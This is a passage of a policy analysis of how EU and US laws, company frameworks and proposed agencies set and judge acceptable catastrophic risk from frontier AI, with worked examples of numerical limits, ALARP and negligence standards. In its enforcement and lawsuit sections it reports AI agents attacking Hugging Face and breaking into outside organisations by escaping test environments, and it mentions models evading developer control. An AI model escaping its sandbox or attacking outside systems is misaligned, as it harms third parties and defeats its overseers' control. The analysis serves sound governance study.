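The code's preamble invokes the precautionary principle for risks where poor or missing data prevent a complete assessment. The practical consequence is modest, in that companies should consider trends in AI research and adoption when they list risks. The code has no equivalent of Anthropic's precautionary classification, although a wide safety margin would often have the same effect.

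### The decision to proceed and the Model Report

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. Where necessary, it must also restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. No American law in the table requires a finding about risk. The weakness of Measure 4.2 is that the company judges its own model by criteria it wrote.

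The company then has to defend the finding in a Model Report for the AI Office. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, explain how it decided to go ahead, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. This amounts to a safety case, though it isn't called one, and the last item resembles the buffer that Buhl and colleagues proposed. The company must also provide its risk estimates, the results of all relevant tests, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. It must explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. If no independent evaluator took part, the company has to justify that.

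An AI company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, but it doesn't need the office's approval. Unlike a British offshore operator, it can therefore send its report on launch day.

The company may take up to 15 business days more to send most of the report if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it immediately supplies an interim report. The interim report must give the company's reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the wider risk landscape, but the test results can follow later. The regulator may therefore read the conclusion three weeks before it sees the evidence, and millions of people could be using the model by then. Only the report can be late, because the code still requires the company to finish the assessment before release.

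After release, a company must update the report whenever it has good reason to think the justification no longer holds, for example because of a serious incident, new tools or a better test. If the company is changing the model, it must complete a new assessment before customers get the change. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time". The company must also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the company can show that the model is as safe as one already judged safe.

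The code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where necessary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Outsiders may therefore see little of these documents, which leaves mainly the AI Office to challenge a company's risk estimates. The independent experts who led drafting of the safety chapter recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff, and assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to submit reports. They also warned that the training threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

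### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". If these fail, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, impose fines, or have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A fine of 3% of yearly revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, which is six hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

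The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The office asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Early enforcement will probably concentrate on missing documents, because a regulator can prove those much more easily than a bad risk assessment.

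In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests included questions about whether the companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

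Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies were testing. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

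That reading would let the Commission punish an escape, but if the duty to assess risk begins only when the model gets out, the law would not require an assessment while it could still prevent the harm. Bloomberg's sources suggest another reading, in which the escapes count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would fit Article 55 and the code better, since signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life. It would also make the exemption much narrower than developers have assumed. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

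### SB 1047 and the retreat from findings

American lawmakers have tried to require findings about risk, but have more than once removed the requirement before it took effect. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 went furthest. Under the version introduced that February, a developer would have had to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as enabling weapons that cause mass casualties.

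The draft put the burden of proof on the developer without requiring it to know in advance what a new model could do, which nobody can predict reliably. A developer could make the determination if the planned model would be no more capable than one already known to lack the dangerous abilities. A developer at the frontier usually couldn't, but it could still train if it first secured the model against theft, wrote a safety protocol and made sure it could shut the model down.

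Legislators dropped the determination as the bill progressed. The final text still required developers to have a safety protocol before training and, before release, to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm. It prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of doing so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

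Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has no such prohibition. According to an analysis for the California Assembly's *SB 53* hearing, the bill's supporters made further concessions by removing independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million.

New York followed the same path. The RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers reportedly agreed to changes to get the governor's signature (JD Supra, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on California's. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million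 to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

Suppose a developer's own assessment gives a new model a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and it releases the model anyway. Under SB 53, the developer complies if it summarises the assessment honestly and its framework contains no limit that 5% would breach. Under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, the state could have argued that a 5% risk was unreasonable, so the developer would have had to consider whether a judge would agree with its decision. However, "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard, and a court would probably have applied it only after something went wrong.

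### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

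The definition would exclude both the invoice fraud described earlier and the ransomware that Murray and colleagues modelled, because each incident is small. If a criminal closely directs a model during a cyberattack, the attack apparently falls outside the definition even if it does $2 billion of damage. The EU code's category of cyber offence has no such restriction. A developer could satisfy SB 53 without assessing the form of misuse with the best risk estimates.

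SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that explains how they define capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and review the results before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't set the capability thresholds or require any particular method. When a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the summary. Google's three-week delay in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card would now break the law if the model met the size threshold, since SB 53 makes no exception for models that a company calls "experimental".

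SB 53's strongest provision makes a large developer's voluntary promises enforceable by requiring it to comply with its own framework or face a penalty, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Unfortunately, this also rewards developers for promising little, because a promise to "consider" the risk of a biological attack is much harder to break than a commitment to keep that risk below a stated figure. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk has a similar effect, but it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest estimate with a wide range should be safe to publish.

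A developer can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. It might therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and explain the change weeks later. The summary due at release would limit how much it could hide, but outsiders would have no chance to object before the release.

SB 53 covers internal deployment more clearly than the AI Act does. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are confidential, and the law gives the office no power to stop the internal use.

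New York's version differs from California's in ways that could matter. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" them. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries. The office can also make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley's April 2026 alert) points out, so New York could make its requirements more specific without passing another law.

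From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to verification. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor examines whether the developer has complied. Nobody has to verify that the risk is low, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it perfectly.

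Compliance audits are still worth having, because in some of the worst failures so far, a company wasn't doing what it thought it was doing. An auditor who checked every place where Anthropic's classifiers were supposed to run might have found the lapse months earlier. An audit would have been much less likely to catch the intermediate danger that METR found missing from Anthropic's first Risk Report, because finding it takes someone who is allowed to question the reasoning as well as the records.

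MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three laws' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. If that approach becomes the standard, American developers will have to disclose much more than they did in 2024, but they will still decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

### Federal access and the June 2026 withdrawal

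In June 2026 a presidential executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

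The federal approach has the opposite fault to the state laws. Officials evidently judged the risk of two models and acted within days, which no state agency could do under SB 53. But developers don't know what standard the models failed, or what had changed by 1 July. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A company can't prepare a safety case for a limit it doesn't know, and outsiders can't tell whether officials would treat a competitor's model the same way.

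Thirty days is enough to test a model's hacking ability but too short for a thorough review of a developer's whole argument. METR spent about ten weeks on Anthropic's internal data for the automated research threshold alone. Since 30 days is the maximum, a developer could offer much less time.

### The Seoul commitments and the Paris Call

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are among the oldest promises of this kind and the strictest on paper. Each company promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and faces no penalty for failing to set them. A year later, Collman and colleagues reviewed the frameworks of five signatories and found that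 none of the five companies had stated how much residual risk it would accept.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November 2026, is less demanding. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

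## Standards a regulator could use to judge a risk assessment

Current laws mostly let AI developers decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. A regulator with the power to refuse a release would need its own standard. It could set a numerical limit, require the developer to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ask whether the developer took reasonable care. It could also ask experts whether the developer's argument is strong enough, or compare the model with a benchmark.

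These standards can give different answers in the same case. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that could help someone cause a disaster that kills 1,000 people. The developer's analysts put the probability of such a disaster at 5 in 100,000 a year as a central estimate and 1 in 1,000 as an upper estimate. The developer could add a safeguard that costs $1 million a year and halves the risk. These figures are invented, but the twentyfold gap between the estimates is much narrower than the 200-fold range in the ransomware model described earlier.

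### A numerical limit

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and space flight require or recommend numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. The operator normally has to show that its estimated risk is below the limit.

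Suppose the AI regulator's limit for a disaster of this size is 1 in 10,000 a year. The central estimate meets the limit and the upper estimate breaks it tenfold, so the regulator must also say which estimate counts. It might choose the average. If there is a 90% chance that the central figure is right and a 10% chance that the upper one is, the average risk is:

0.9 × 0.00005 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000145

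That average is above the limit, and more than two thirds of it comes from the upper estimate. The average exceeds the limit if the upper estimate has more than about a 5% chance of being right. A developer that reports only its central estimate can therefore leave out most of the risk.

A limit on risk lets the developer choose its own safeguards, which Koessler and colleagues consider an advantage while the technology is changing quickly. But a developer that meets the limit has no reason to reduce the risk further, even if it could do so cheaply.

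### As low as reasonably practicable

The ALARP standard addresses that weakness by requiring the developer to keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Koessler and colleagues trace the standard to Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Under the Act, an employer accused of doing too little has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Many industries combine ALARP with a numerical limit. An operator may not proceed if the risk is above the limit, and must still make the risk ALARP if it is below.

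Suppose the regulator values averting a death at $10 million and considers anything over three times that amount grossly disproportionate. On the central estimate, the model would cause an average of 0.05 deaths a year. The safeguard would avert half of them at $40 million per death averted, so the developer could skip it. On the upper estimate, the safeguard would avert 0.5 deaths a year at $2 million each, so the developer would have to buy it. The developer would also have to buy it if the regulator used an average with 90% weight on the central estimate and 10% on the upper one, because the cost would be about $14 million per death averted.

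If the regulator chose a multiple of five instead of three, the developer would have to buy the safeguard on either estimate. Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues call ALARP vague and say it leads to harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. A regulator could answer the charge of vagueness by publishing its multiple and the value it puts on a life.

ALARP works less well for human extinction. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, so even a negligible probability would make the risk unacceptable. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because the risk owner may stop adding safeguards when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. But at $10 million a life, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a safeguard that cut the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth $80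 million a year. Nobody can tell whether a safeguard achieves that reduction, so the calculation could justify almost any expense.

### Reasonable care

Reasonable care comes from the law of negligence, under which people are liable for harm if they took less care than a reasonable person would have. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A person is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

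B < P × L

The safeguard only halves the risk, so its cost should be compared with half of the expected loss, P × L. A thousand deaths at $10 million each make a loss of $10 billion. The safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $250,000 a year on the central estimate, which would make leaving it out reasonable, but $5 million on the upper estimate, which would make leaving it out careless. On the 90/10 average, it would prevent $725,000, which is still less than it costs, so the Hand formula would not require it. ALARP would still require the safeguard at that figure because it deliberately favours safety over cost.

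Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and they also consider what the developer could have foreseen and what other companies in the industry do. The person suing normally has to prove that carelessness probably caused the harm, so uncertainty tends to help the developer. A developer whose own analysts had recorded a risk of 1 in 1,000 would struggle to argue that the disaster was unforeseeable, which gives companies a reason not to write down an upper estimate.

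### A strong argument judged by experts

Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" standard, under which the developer has to persuade reviewers that its model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. The burden of proof is on the developer, as in a traditional safety case. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and says it would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

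Expert reviewers of the invented case would ask why the two estimates are so far apart. If the analysts doubted that the model's filters could withstand jailbreaks, the developer could test the filters and perhaps bring the upper estimate down. If the analysts disagreed about how many people want to cause such a disaster, further tests of the model wouldn't help, and the reviewers might insist on the safeguard.

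This standard adapts best to different kinds of uncertainty, but its results are the hardest to predict. Suppose the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000 without the model, and the model would raise it by half on the central estimate and make it eleven times as high on the upper one. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether an increase of half is "significant" when the added risk is only 1 in 20,000. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to get developers to apply acceptance criteria consistently enough for outsiders to compare them.

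### Comparison with a benchmark

A regulator could use a careful human as a benchmark. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This comparison is workable because the vehicles do the same job as human drivers, and records of drivers' accidents exist. A regulator could similarly compare how often a coding agent and a careful engineer delete a customer's data by mistake. The benchmark is harder to apply to an AI system that advises millions of strangers a day, because no human does that, or to one that might help someone cause a disaster, because a careful expert would refuse to help. Murray and colleagues note that the risk of AI escaping human control has no baseline without AI.

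The other common benchmark is what people can already do with existing tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. This is often fair, since blocking such a model would achieve little.

Suppose nine tenths of the estimated risk would exist anyway, because attackers would use a rival's model instead. The marginal risk would then be 5 in a million on the central estimate and 1 in 10,000 on the upper one. The developer would meet the numerical limit on both estimates without adding any safeguard. But it would also have to estimate the risk from the rival's model, which it knows much less about than its own. The framework acknowledges that most evaluations of open models don't make such comparisons systematically. It adds that a comparison at release can't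 establish how much harm the model will eventually do, because users can weaken its protections by training it further.

Small increases can also accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. If the total risk starts at 5 in 100,000 and each release raises it by a fifth, the fourth release adds less than 2 in 100,000 but takes the total past 1 in 10,000. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore warns against using other models as the only baseline, especially for open-weight models.

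A fixed baseline avoids the problem. Anthropic's policy suggests one for novel biological and chemical weapons, comparing the help a model gives with the help available in a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

| Standard | Who must prove it | On the central estimate (5 in 100,000) | On the upper estimate (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Developer | Release | No release until the risk falls tenfold; the safeguard only halves it |
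| ALARP, up to $30 million per death averted | Developer | Safeguard optional, at $40 million per death | Safeguard required, at $2 million per death |
| Reasonable care | Usually whoever sues | Leaving out the safeguard is reasonable | Leaving out the safeguard is careless |
| Strong argument | Developer | Reviewers could disagree | Developer must explain the estimate or add safeguards |
| Marginal risk, applied to the same limit | Developer | Release, at 5 in a million | Release, at 1 in 10,000 |

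### Anthropic's move towards marginal risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the company's old promise to keep the risks from its own models acceptable, but with an exception. If a competitor developed a dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this passage, finds a similar clause in OpenAI's framework, and notes that such clauses tie a company's standards to industry practice instead of the absolute level of risk.

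The 2026 policy made the exception much more prominent. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not match them. They say it now starts from weaker commitments and promises more only if competitors do the same or it has a clear lead. For example, protecting its models against theft by foreign states is now a recommendation for the industry.

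The standard is only partly based on marginal risk, because Anthropic must also analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk. If it uses marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it has done to press for regulation.

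Anthropic gave other reasons for the change besides the fear of falling behind and the ambiguity of its tests. It said that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that some of the strongest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research institute, judged in a report that defending a model against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced an expensive pause.

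The main objection is that every developer can justify its own model by citing the others. If ten companies offer equally capable models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would barely reduce the risk, because attackers would switch to one of the other nine. If all ten keep their models available for this reason, the total risk remains just as high. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing comparable risk reports.

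They nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably than at first. They thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to maintain a commitment it would probably break. Under the old policy, Anthropic would also have had an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The new policy keeps some of that incentive, since a small marginal risk can still justify a release if the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust agree.

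A regulator can apply the same absolute limit to all ten companies at once, so it doesn't have Anthropic's justification for relying on marginal risk. The argument from marginal risk is much stronger for a company acting alone than for a government. Marginal risk remains relevant to models the government can't control, such as foreign ones or those whose weights anyone can download.

### Amodei's proposal for an approval agency

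In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed regulating AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He argued that disclosure rules had been right while the risks were unclear but were no longer enough. He wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could then block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks.

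Under Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), an agency could act if a developer hadn't published the required reports, or if its evaluator lacked independence, qualifications, time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

The framework suggests that lawmakers could prevent overreach by barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. In the invented case, suppose the developer and its evaluator both estimated the risk at 5 in 100,000, while the agency's staff believed it was 1 in 1,000. The agency couldn't intervene on the basis of its staff's estimate, so the choice of evaluator would largely determine the outcome. Anthropic recognises that companies may shop for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best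 ones at random.

OpenAI had published a weaker proposal eight days earlier, in which the evaluator can't block a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most of what OpenAI's plan needs doesn't exist yet, including definitions of thresholds and institutions to do the assessing. Anthropic's plan has much the same problem, since the company admits that no mature system of independent evaluators exists.

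Some people prefer to compare AI with drugs, which American companies can't sell until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them. The regulator requires a company to run experiments and decides whether to grant a licence based on the results. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubt that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI, because the product is hard to define, its harms are deeply uncertain, and many different companies take part in building and using it. They think better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these difficulties.

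Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes licensing altogether. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that AI's risks are too varied for one body to handle. He also fears pressure from the industry and its opponents, and thinks a licensing agency would concentrate too much power over such a widely used technology. His objection about scope is weaker against Amodei's plan, which covers only four kinds of risk. His worry about power is harder to dismiss, because the government has already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models under an unpublished standard.

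Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Amodei of trying to lock in his company's dominance. Anthropic's framework partly addresses this concern by exempting smaller developers. It covers only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development.

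### The thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

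Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the assessment's result. Evaluators would report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could suspend its development or use.

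Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people, or about AI-powered fraud. The word "imminent" may restrict the government even more. The disaster in the invented case would kill 20 times as many people as the bill requires, but a judge probably wouldn't call a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 imminent, let alone 5 in 100,000. So the bill would probably allow the release on either estimate. It also appears narrower than Anthropic's June framework, which referred to "significant" risk and included automated research.

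The bill would override some state laws on AI. In June, Anthropic said that Congress should do this only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives introduced by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

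### Hassabis's industry-funded standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of evaluator, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that American brokerage firms fund and the government oversees. TechCentral reports that AI companies would fund the new body, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States, whatever its country of origin.

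The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within about a day. Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of 2026, but as of July he had not decided how it would enforce its decisions or get Chinese developers to take part.

An industry-funded body could probably hire experts faster than a government agency, and companies might share more with it. But it would depend on the companies for money and, at first, for permission to test anything. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argued that comparable international bodies in finance succeeded because countries faced real penalties for ignoring them, and that without penalties the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

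The body would also need a criterion for how much risk to accept. Tests for hacking or deception can show what a model does, but the body's board would still have to decide whether a risk of 5 in 100,000 is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to make that decision, because the public bears the risk.

### Courts after the event

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. That is close to claiming that the company failed to take reasonable care.

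A court has some advantages over an agency that must decide in advance. It can examine what happened and order a company to hand over internal documents. It also doesn't have to predict every kind of harm. If OpenAI loses, other developers will learn something about which precautions a court expects during testing.

However, courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, which is too late when a disaster could kill 1,000 people. The threat of a lawsuit can still encourage precautions, but a developer worth $2 billion can't lose more than that, even if it causes $10 billion of harm. On the upper estimate, halving the risk would save the developer an expected $1 million a year, just enough to pay for the safeguard, although the benefit to the public would be five times as large.

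Lawmakers can also limit liability. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill under which frontier developers would not be liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic was backing an opposing bill. Such a limit would weaken the courts most in the largest disasters, where the incentive to take care matters most.

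### Secret tests and regulators' expertise

Whoever judges a model has to decide how much of the test to reveal. Critics of the US government's unpublished testing framework point out that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. Semafor replies in an August 2026 article that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the government has no real standard to hide. Semafor also sees a case for secrecy if officials mainly want early warning of what new models can do in cyber warfare.

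A regulator has good reason to keep individual test questions secret, since developers could train their models to answer them, but much less reason to hide the acceptance criterion. It could publish its risk limit, say whether the limit applies to the average or the upper estimate, and explain each refusal, all without revealing information that would help someone attack a power station.

Regulators may find expertise harder to obtain than openness. Amodei concedes that they often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, and Semafor notes that private companies have much more knowledge of AI safety than government does. Ball would rely on private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research to check developers' claims. Anthropic suggests that governments fund such groups and eventually build the capacity to do the work themselves.

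The choice of standard affects how much expertise the regulator needs. To apply a numerical limit or ALARP, its staff must be able to recognise a bad estimate, but they can publish the rule and check each calculation against it. When they decide whether an argument is "strong", they must rely mostly on their own judgement, so a developer with better experts has a greater advantage.

### Altman and Brockman's capability limits

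On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that the limits would change over time, and that a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

One suggestion is to measure a model's ability by its perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models have lower scores. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. The measure takes little computation and doesn't require testers to think of every dangerous task in advance.

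Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the limits would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That stage of training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

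Even with a perfect measure of a model's ability, companies would know only when they had to argue that the model was safe. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one has working filters and anyone can download the other's weights. The companies would still have to agree on what counts as "adequate safeguards", and for that they would need a standard for the risk itself.
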